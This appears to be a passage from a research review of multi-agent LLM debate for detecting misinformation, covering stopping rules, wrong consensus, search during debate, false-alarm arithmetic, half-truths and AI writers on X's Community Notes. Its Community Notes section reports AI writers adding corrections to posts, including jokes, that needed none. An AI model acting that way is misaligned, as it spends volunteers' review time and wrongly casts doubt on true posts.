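
S is the number of judges who are correct. BB is the beta-binomial distribution, which allows for some items being harder than others by giving each item its own chance of a correct verdict. The parameters α and β control how these chances vary. The formula mixes two such distributions, with weights w and 1 − w, because the counts often form two groups. By the second round of revision, the judges were usually all correct or all wrong on an item.

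The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic then measures how much the fitted distribution of the judges' accuracy has changed since the previous round:

Dₜ = max |Fₜ(x) − Fₜ₋₁(x)|

Fₜ(x) is the share of the distribution at or below an accuracy of x after round t. If 30% of the distribution is at or below an accuracy of 0.5 after one round and 34% is after the next, the gap at 0.5 is 0.04. The debate stops when the largest gap at any x has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

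In the experiments, the adaptive rule stopped debates after two to eight rounds instead of ten, and accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point. On TruthfulQA, the collection of questions about popular misconceptions, four models stopped after five or six rounds and lost 0.1 to 0.6 points. But stopping every debate after three rounds would have worked almost as well. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the adaptive rule used four to eight rounds on the six collections and was only 0.03 to 0.61 points more accurate than a fixed three-round debate, differences much smaller than the margins of error.

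The rule has a more basic limitation for misinformation detection. It counts right verdicts, so it can't be used to stop a debate about a new claim, for which the right answer isn't known. It can only help a designer choose a debate length from labelled examples. It also measures the collection as a whole, so the distribution could stay the same even if the judges changed from right to wrong on ten items and from wrong to right on ten others.

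*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes a stopping rule for individual debates. A judge scores how far the agents agree, and a statistical test of the kind used to monitor clinical trials determines when the debate should stop. This removes the need for known answers, but the test still measures whether the agents agree rather than whether they are right.

Hu and colleagues compared their method with the judged debate from *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged debate scored lower on all five datasets. On TruthfulQA, for example, it scored 70.87% and their method scored 74.30%. They suspect that judged debate gives the wrong side too good a chance to persuade the judge. They did not apply their stopping rule to judged debate.

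### Settled but wrong

In the central experiment, ending the debate once results stabilized would have been the wrong strategy for subtle errors. Accuracy levelled off only after the third round, by which time most of the decline had happened.

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a consensus debate settles on a wrong answer. Three different models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, debated 4,158 multiple-choice exam questions for four rounds. They disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and 23.9% of these ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer. About one in seven of all the final unanimous answers was wrong.

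Wang and colleagues' remedy is to send doubtful cases to a person. Each model gives a probability for every option, and the system averages these. It keeps every option whose average probability is above a cut-off, which they set using questions with known answers so that the right option would remain about 95% of the time. If only one option remains, the system gives that answer. Otherwise, a person chooses among the remaining options.

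This flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers, but also 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. Someone would therefore have to review almost 1,600 of the 4,020 unanimous answers to catch 480 mistakes. A simpler rule, which flagged an answer if its average probability was below 95%, caught almost as many mistakes (79.4%) and flagged fewer right answers (26.8%).

For true-or-false verdicts, a list of possible answers gives the reviewer little information, so the simpler rule is probably good enough. Both rules depend on the models showing some doubt, so neither will flag a passage with a subtle error if a judge confidently accepts it. The 95% figure also holds only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, and someone who plants false passages would have a reason to make them different.

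### A judge that can ask for another round

Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025), in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, let the judge decide when to stop. Their system debates a claim only when the evidence conflicts. GPT-4o writes five search queries and collects ten articles from the web. It checks whether each article is relevant and whether it supports or refutes the claim. It also gives the article a weight from 0 to 6, one point for each feature of a scientific paper that it contains, such as an experimental setup or a discussion of limitations. The system then calculates an agreement score:

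σ = Σ(r × w × v) / Σ(r × w)

A claim's score is the total weight of the relevant articles that support it minus the total weight of those that refute it, divided by the total weight of all relevant articles. A score of 0.7 or more settles the claim as true, and −0.7 or less settles it as false. Suppose four relevant articles with a weight of 5 each support a claim and one with a weight of 4 refutes it. The score is (20 − 4) / 24, or 0.67, which falls between the two thresholds, so the claim goes to debate.

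One debater receives passages from the supporting articles and the other from the refuting ones. After each round, the judge chooses "support", "refute" or "continue", and it must give a verdict by the fifth round. The table compares this method's macro-F1 on three collections of health claims with that of the best earlier system, which repeatedly asks questions and searches for answers.

| Collection | Claims | Without debate | With debate | Earlier system |
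|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 188 | 85.5 | 83.1 | 87.8 |
| TREC-Health | 113 | 78.3 | 81.4 | 80.6 |
| HealthFC | 327 | 74.3 | 82.4 | 81.0 |

Debate clearly helped on HealthFC, but it slightly lowered the score on SciFact. The lead over the earlier system on TREC-Health is about one claim. These scores are the best of three runs for each system, so typical results would be somewhat lower.

The paper doesn't show how many rounds the judge used or how well it would have done with a fixed number, so it is unclear whether letting the judge decide when to stop helped. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, people who had that choice sometimes stopped too early.

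The system also gives both debaters the same number of articles. If seven articles support a claim and three refute it, each side gets three, so the judge no longer sees that most of the evidence supports the claim. This might explain the lower score on SciFact, although Chen, Tsai and Peng didn't test it.

### Searching again during the debate

Later rounds seem to be useful when they bring in new facts, and *Tool-MAD*, from January 2026, gives debaters a way to find them. One debater searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. In each round, they read each other's previous answer, write a new query if necessary and receive three documents.

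One debate was about a claim on how many runs the baseball player Mel Ott had batted in. The first searches found single-season figures, which weren't enough to settle the claim. A later search for "total career RBIs" found the exact total, 1,860, and the system reached the right verdict. Without that figure, the debaters could have argued for several more rounds about whether a total was plausible.

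The researchers tested the system with GPT-4o-mini on 200 claims from each of four collections. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of the same model alone, debate without a search, and debate with one search beforehand.

| Collection | Model alone | Debate, no search | Debate, one search | Tool-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 62.0 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| FEVEROUS | 37.0 | 36.5 | 66.0 | 71.5 |
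| FAVIQ | 56.0 | 68.0 | 75.5 | 77.5 |
| AVeriTeC | 33.0 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 62.0 |

Most of the improvement came from having evidence at all. When Tool-MAD used the original claim as its query in every round, accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points, or five claims out of 200, and didn't change on FAVIQ. Using two different sources mattered more. Average accuracy was 71.0% when one debater searched Wikipedia and the other searched the web, but 63.3% when both searched Wikipedia. On FEVER, accuracy rose until the third round and fell slightly in the fourth, so more rounds don't always help, even when debaters can search.

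Adding a search to Debate-to-Detect, as ED2D does, brought a similarly modest gain of 1.4 to 3.8 points. But most claims in these collections probably don't require the judge to spot a small error in a number or date, so the average gain may understate how much a search would help with those that do.

### Why a search could expose a small error

An argument about plausibility can't separate two plausible dates. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes this precise:

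new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the date is 1966) / P(evidence if the date is 2006)

The defender's point that Iran held a census in 1966 is true whichever census counted Lukhi's 35 inhabitants, so the defender is equally likely to make it whether the claim is true or false. The point therefore shouldn't change the judge's belief, even if the defender repeats it for five rounds.

Suppose a search finds a separate record that gives 2006. If such records give the right year 95% of the time and any particular wrong year 1% of the time, the odds shift by a factor of 95 in favour of 2006. The shift would be the same if the passage had said 1986 or 2106, because a direct comparison of two dates doesn't depend on how far apart they are. A search could therefore help most with subtle errors, where argument works worst. This fits Aarnes and Setty's finding that a small model given correct evidence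 caught most altered numbers, even when the change was small.

The calculation assumes that the second source is independent. If that source copied the altered passage, it would give 1966 whether or not the date was true, so its agreement would not be evidence. But a judge that mistook it for an independent record would shift its odds by 95 to 1 towards the false date. A search can therefore make a detector more confident in an error, especially for facts like the Lukhi census, because other websites often copy such details from Wikipedia.

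Tool-MAD's quality check doesn't prevent this. Its faithfulness score is the share of statements in a debater's answer that the retrieved documents support, so a debater that repeats 1966 from a false page gets a perfect score. In the health system, ten articles that all repeated the same mistake would produce perfect agreement, so the claim would never reach a debate. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* also reports that both open and commercial models rely too heavily on external text, accurate or not.

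A source can also be accurate but refer to a different time than the claim does. In one Tool-MAD debate about the police chief of Fort Myers, Florida, a web search found that the chief had recently died, which seemed to refute the claim. The claim's label in the collection was "supported", because the claim had been true when the label was written. A detector has to work out what date a claim refers to before it can treat a newer source as a correction.

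### Which remedies have faced subtle errors?

Only SR-DCR has results specifically for subtle errors. The next table ranks the remedies by how closely their tests match that problem, not by accuracy.

| Rank | Remedy | What the researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SR-DCR | Passages with dates wrong by 20 to 200 years, with separate results for each offset |
| 2 | Zhu and colleagues' predictors; the one-sentence warning about unreliable information | False passages, not sorted by size of error |
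| 3 | Tool-MAD, ED2D and the health system | True and false claims, not sorted by size of error |
| 4 | Adaptive stopping; sending doubtful answers to a person | Judging tasks and exam questions, without planted false passages |

SR-DCR's top ranking is based on about 60 subtle errors per model, all of them wrong dates, and on models released by early 2025. The argument for searching is stronger, because a search can supply a fact that is in neither the passage nor the model's memory. The two methods could be combined by having SR-DCR's critic search for the date without seeing the passage, but none of these studies tested this.

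## How well would debate serve as a defence on a real platform?

Researchers usually test debate on collections where about half the claims are false. The share is probably much smaller on a social media platform, so the same detector would raise many more false alarms for each false claim it caught. ED2D, the debate system that searches Wikipedia, is a useful example because Han and colleagues tested it on real claims and reported its error counts. On Snopes25, it caught 203 of the 252 false claims and wrongly rejected 50 of the 196 true ones.

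### From error rates to wrong flags

Suppose a platform runs ED2D on 1,000 claims, of which 5% are false, and flags every claim that the system rejects.

False claims caught = 50 × 203/252 ≈ 40

True claims wrongly flagged = 950 × 50/196 ≈ 242

Share of flags that are right = 40 / (40 + 242) ≈ 14%

Only about one flag in seven is right. The next table repeats the calculation for 1,000 claims of which half are false.

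| | 5% false | 50% false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 40 of 50 | 403 of 500 |
| True claims wrongly flagged | 242 of 950 | 128 of 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 76% |
| False claims among those not flagged | 10 of 718 | 97 of 469 |

The detector performs equally well in both columns. It flags 80.6% of false claims and 25.5% of true ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false by about 3.2. When 5% of claims are false, a flag raises those odds only from 1:19 to about 1:6.

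That is still useful for choosing what people should check first. If 5% of claims are false, human checkers who review only the flagged claims would find one false claim for every seven they read, compared with one in 20 if they picked claims at random. They would miss ten of the 50 false claims. If 50% of claims are false, screening saves less work (1.3 reviews per false claim instead of 2) and lets 97 false claims through.

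Automatic labels need far more accurate flags. If 5% of claims were false, six of every seven claims that ED2D labelled "false" would be true. If 50% were false, about one in four would be true, which might be tolerable for a mild prompt such as a link to further reading but not for a verdict. Automatic removal would not be justified in either case, since for every 1,000 claims checked the platform would delete 242 true ones in the first case and 128 in the second. For 90% of flags to be right when 5% of claims are false, ED2D would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 25.5% to under 0.5% without catching fewer false claims.

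The false-alarm rate may be lower on ordinary posts. Snopes presumably investigated the true claims in its collection because people doubted them, and everyday true claims should be easier to accept. But even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, fewer than half of the flagged claims would be false if 5% of all claims were false. Many posts also contain jokes or opinions instead of factual claims, and ED2D would still have to label them true or false.

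A platform can improve these odds by checking only posts that users have already reported. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested an AI fact-checker on X, where such systems receive a post only after enough users have flagged it as potentially misleading. The model judged that 29.0% of these posts were unlikely to mislead anyone, and that it had too little evidence to write about another 6.9%. These are the model's own judgements, but they suggest that a queue of reported posts is closer to the 50% column than to the 5% one. However, the detector would miss any false posts that nobody reports.

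### What a wrong verdict does to readers

False alarms and misses do more damage if readers believe them. Han and colleagues tested this with two cohorts of 100 native English speakers. The first judged claims that ED2D had classified correctly, and the second judged claims that it had misclassified.

Each cohort had four groups of 25. One group saw only the claims. The other three also saw ED2D's verdict with the full debate and its evidence, the article by Snopes's editors, or both. Every participant judged ten true and ten false claims. The experimenters warned them that some explanations might come from AI and be unreliable, and offered a bonus for accurate answers. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

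| Claims | Claim only | With ED2D | With Snopes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, ED2D right | 63.6 | 80.4 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| True, ED2D right | 67.4 | 81.2 | 88.8 | 92.4 |
| False, ED2D wrong | 59.6 | 42.0 | 81.2 | 68.0 |
| True, ED2D wrong | 68.8 | 52.0 | 82.8 | 75.6 |

ED2D's wrong verdicts influenced readers about as much as its correct ones. On false claims, a correct verdict raised readers' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 17.6. Adding a correct Snopes article repaired only part of the harm. Readers who saw both explanations were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 81.2% for those who saw Snopes alone. Readers' willingness to share false claims that ED2D had labelled true rose from 3.09 to 3.55 on a seven-point scale. When ED2D labelled true claims false, readers' average belief in those claims fell from 4.28 to 2.95.

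These effects can be combined with the flags in the 5% example. A right flag on a false claim raises a reader's chance of judging it correctly by 16.8 points, and a wrong flag on a true claim happens to lower it by exactly the same amount. For a reader who saw all the flags,

change in correct judgements = (40 − 242) × 0.168 ≈ −34

So if a platform showed only ED2D's "false" verdicts, this reader would make about 34 fewer correct judgements per 1,000 claims. If it showed a verdict on every claim, the reader would make about 62 more correct judgements, mostly because of reassurance about true claims. The figure of 62 is probably too high, because people in an experiment about truthfulness are likely to doubt more true claims than people scrolling through a feed, so they have more to gain from reassurance.

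The study had only 25 people in each group, and the two cohorts judged different claims. It also had no group that read an explanation from a single model. Readers might follow any fluent AI explanation as readily as a debate, so the harm may have little to do with debate itself. Wrong verdicts hurt accuracy most on claims about politics, entertainment and current events, which are common topics on social media.

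One encouraging result came from a later test, in which participants in the first cohort judged ten new claims without help. Those who had seen ED2D's explanations were right 75.9% of the time, compared with 66.9% for those who had seen none. The Snopes group did better, with 78.4% on true claims and 84.8% on false ones. (The paper reports an overall score of 78.6% for this group, but those two figures average 81.6%.) The experimenters did not give this test to the cohort that had read ED2D's wrong verdicts, so the lasting effect of a bad explanation is unknown.

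### When authors choose how far to depart from the truth

A detector's average accuracy depends on the mix of errors in the test:

average accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here aᵢ is the accuracy on errors of size i, and wᵢ is the share of errors of that size. In the central experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave each of the five offsets the same weight. After five rounds of debate, the judges' accuracy on altered passages averaged 26.7%, but it was only 15.3% when the date was wrong by 20 years. If every false passage had a date wrong by 20 years, the same judges' accuracy would fall to 15.3%.

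Authors won't always prefer the smallest error, because small errors often do little damage. The invented figures below show the trade-off.

| Size of error | Damage if accepted | Chance of detection | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Medium | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Large | 10 | 90% | 1.0 |

A test with equal numbers of errors of each size would give an expected damage of 1.7 per false text, but an author who chose medium errors would cause 2.5, nearly 50% more. A defence should therefore be judged by its result on the size of error that causes the most expected damage, rather than by its average over all sizes. That size depends on the subject, since a small change does far more harm in a drug dose than in the date of a village census.

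People can also write texts specifically to mislead automated checkers. Wei and colleagues argue for measuring the risk to the whole information ecosystem instead of accuracy on fixed collections. They also argue for human review that others can audit.

### Half-truths and missing context

Every altered passage in the central experiment contains a false date, but a text can mislead without stating anything false. Suppose a politician raises the national debt by 20%, cuts it by 15% later in the same term, and then mentions only the cut. A debt of 100 would have risen to 120 and then fallen to 102, so the claim is true even though the debt is higher than when the term began.

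Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, built a test for such half-truths from about 15,000 political claims, each labelled true, half-true or false. Existing systems did badly because they check what a claim states and ignore what it leaves out. The paper's method, TRACER, uses one agent and no debate. It infers what the claim is meant to suggest and estimates whether the omitted facts would undermine that suggestion. Adding TRACER to existing systems improved their F1 on half-truths by up to 16 points.

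*Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested debate and other methods on the same claims. In its debate system, RADAR, two debaters and a judge share 20 retrieved passages. A debater called the Politician uses the evidence to build a persuasive case for the claim, while another called the Scientist looks for weak support and missing context. After at most three rounds, the judge chooses one of the three labels. The table shows results in per cent with GPT-4o-mini. FIRE is a single-agent method that alternates between searching and checking.

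| Method | Debate? | Accuracy | F1, half-true | F1, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | No | 60.3 | 34.1 | 30.7 |
| RADAR with a single agent | No | 58.4 | 41.5 | 41.2 |
| Debate-to-Detect | Yes | 63.0 | 39.7 | 36.3 |
| RADAR | Yes | 77.7 | 56.5 | 45.6 |

RADAR's lead on half-truths is large, and it was about as large with two other models. Debate-to-Detect did slightly worse on half-truths than RADAR's single agent, so arguing for and against a claim isn't enough by itself. Debate-to-Detect allows only two verdicts, real and fake, which may partly explain its low score.

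Other results from the same paper make the benefit of debate less certain. When the experimenters supplied all the relevant evidence, a single-agent method with TRACER scored 61.5 on half-truths and RADAR scored 61.1. In a smaller test on 150 claims, 50 of each kind, half-true F1 was 60.0 with one debating agent and 60.2 with two. The paper also doesn't compare RADAR with a vote over several single-agent answers. Evidence clearly mattered, since retrieving 20 passages instead of one raised RADAR's accuracy on the small sample from 47% to 70%.

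One claim in the test was that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko had auctioned his 1996 Olympic medal to help Ukrainian children. He did, but in 2012, so the claim misleads anyone who takes it as a response to the war that began in 2022. In an ordinary debate between an advocate and a critic, the critic pointed out the date and called the link to the war misleading, but the judge still ruled the claim true because it was factually accurate. With the Politician and the Scientist, the judge ruled it half-true.

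Both debates brought out the missing fact, but the verdicts differed because only the second judge treated it as relevant. A detector for half-truths therefore needs a judge with clear instructions to consider what a claim implies. The Politician and Scientist also outscored the advocate and critic overall on retrieved evidence, with a macro-F1 of 62.3 compared with 56.4, which makes it less likely that this one example was luck.

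Tang and colleagues examined 50 of RADAR's mistakes by hand. In 28 of them, the system had missed a mismatch in a date, number or scope, such as a percentage outside the stated range. Missing subtle factual errors was therefore its most common failure, even though it was built to look for omissions. RADAR also tends to rate true claims as half-true, because the Scientist can find some missing context in almost anything. Adding a third debater made this worse, and F1 on true claims fell from 46.8 to 30.0 in the small sample.

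RADAR carried over only partly to AVeriTeC, the collection of real claims that He and colleagues used for DebateCV. It reached 74.1% accuracy there, but its F1 was only 23.8 on claims with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, the nearest label to half-true. On the same claims, Debate-to-Detect scored 19.4 and FIRE 7.3.

### What platforms and fact-checkers use now

X's Community Notes is the best documented use of language models for fact-checking on a platform. Users write short corrections with sources, and other users rate them. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree agree that it is helpful. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) reports that Meta launched a version in the United States in April 2025, using X's open-source algorithm, to replace its professional fact-checking programme. YouTube and TikTok have tried similar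 features.

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in 2025. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study from June 2026, counted 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes. Raters approved 18.0% of the AI notes for display, compared with 8.9% of human notes. The AI share of notes had risen to 12.7% by March. In May, the news site Indicator reported that eight AI bots were writing half of X's notes. The two figures may not be comparable, because Indicator charted notes that raters had found helpful and R Street counted every note submitted.

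The AI writers said the post was missing important context in 80.3% of their notes and contained a factual error in 67.9% (a note can give more than one reason). A detector that only recognises false statements would still miss much of what these writers are trying to correct.

Li and Bakker's system is one of these writers. The model Grok-4-fast searches the web and X for evidence about a post. A second model, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the post needs a note and, if so, writes it. Automatic checks then test the note's links, length and tone. No stage uses debate. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts.

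Raters approved 13.1% of these notes for display, compared with 18.0% of human notes on the same set of posts. But the AI usually started later because it had to wait for users to flag a post, and late notes collect fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score (0.21 compared with 0.18). This score doesn't measure accuracy, but critical raters marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often.

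The AI's main weakness was correcting posts that needed no correction. Critical raters gave this reason in 36.6% of their ratings of AI notes and 25.7% of their ratings of human notes. R Street found the same problem across the AI accounts. One note correctly explained the origin of a meme character, but the post was a joke. R Street estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours on ratings that marked AI notes as unnecessary.

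RADAR's treatment of true claims suggests that debate might make this problem worse. Debating whether a post needs a correction might be more useful than debating whether it is true, but none of these studies tested that.

AI writers also make simple factual mistakes. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, an AI account named Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote notes that wrongly disputed the date of a video of a "No Kings" protest. The account later acknowledged the error and confirmed that the video was from 2025. Human approval is supposed to stop such notes from reaching readers.

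Professional fact-checkers use language models more cautiously. *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) describes their growing use to support verification, along with concerns about accuracy, fairness and accountability. Media Rights Agenda's *Poynter Institute Releases 2025 Fact-Checkers Report, Highlighting Crisis, Growth in Industry* reports that fact-checkers use AI mainly to speed up research, translation and production, and that people still make the judgements.

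No platform or fact-checking organisation is publicly known to use debate to reach its verdicts. Some of the AI writers on X might, but X doesn't disclose which models they run on or who operates them. The debate systems closest to practical use are prototypes, such as ED2D, which has a public website where people can start a debate about a claim of their own.

*Multi-Agentic System Leveraging Open-Source LLMs to Mitigate Disinformation Threats* (Kula and Tamajka, 2026) describes another prototype, a consensus debate meant to support human annotators. Three models label a text and explain their labels. If they disagree, a fourth model leads a discussion of up to 20 rounds and chooses the label if they still can't agree. The system was right on 88% of 152 Polish texts. It has no web access because its designers want it to recognise disinformation before anyone has debunked it, but this leaves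 it dependent on prior knowledge.

### Cost and delay compared with a single model that searches

No published study has tested debate and a single current model with web search on the same live posts. RADAR's comparison with FIRE comes closest, although both searched a fixed collection of documents. The table shows each method's accuracy and average tokens per claim with two small models.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, accuracy | Llama 3 8B, tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, tokens |
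|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 50.4% | 755 | 63.9% | 1,026 |
| Debate-to-Detect | 64.1% | 2,483 | 69.0% | 3,687 |
| RADAR | 77.3% | 1,551 | 76.7% | 1,724 |

RADAR used about twice as many tokens as FIRE with Llama, for a gain of 27 points, and 1.7 times as many with Qwen, for a gain of 13. To save tokens, it stops a debate early when the judge is confident in its verdict and sees no need to continue. With Llama, early stopping ended 846 of the 2,000 debates after one round and reduced token use by 15% without lowering accuracy. With Qwen, almost 95% of debates ran for all three rounds, so early stopping saved very little.

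Human review costs far more than computation. R Street assumes that a professional takes between 20 minutes and two hours to check a note, at $55.11 an hour, so each check costs at least $18. According to He and colleagues, DebateCV costs 1.5 cents more per claim than a single model, or $15 more per 1,000 claims. If people review every flag, debate at that price pays for itself by preventing one false alarm per 1,000 claims. Debate-to-Detect and ED2D use more agents and a more expensive model, so they would have to prevent more false alarms.

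Reviewers are also scarce. Of the fact-checking organisations surveyed for Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 45.3% reported falling revenue and 67.2% described their finances as vulnerable. Ryan notes that more than a third had cut staff during the year. Reviewing the 282 flags in the 5% example would take 94 hours at R Street's lowest estimate of 20 minutes per check. A detector with fewer false alarms would help these organisations more than a cheaper one.

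Delay depends on how many steps must run one after another. Debate-to-Detect has roughly 19, including speeches, summary updates and judging. If each took five seconds, a verdict would take about a minute and a half. Li and Bakker's system has about four main steps, which would take about 20 seconds at the same speed. The repeated searches in *Tool-MAD* add to the delay with every round.

A debate with many model calls can be fast if the agents work at the same time. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents that first judge a claim separately, then read one another's arguments and may revise their verdicts. Ordinary code combines the final verdicts. The panel makes six model calls per claim, but each round's three calls can run together, so the debate takes only as long as two calls in sequence.

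Han and colleagues list cheaper scaling and real-time use of ED2D as future work. For a system like Community Notes, an extra minute or two would hardly matter, because AI notes that reached a verdict took a median of 6.0 hours to do so, and one in ten took almost two days. The delay would matter more on a platform that checked posts before they appeared.
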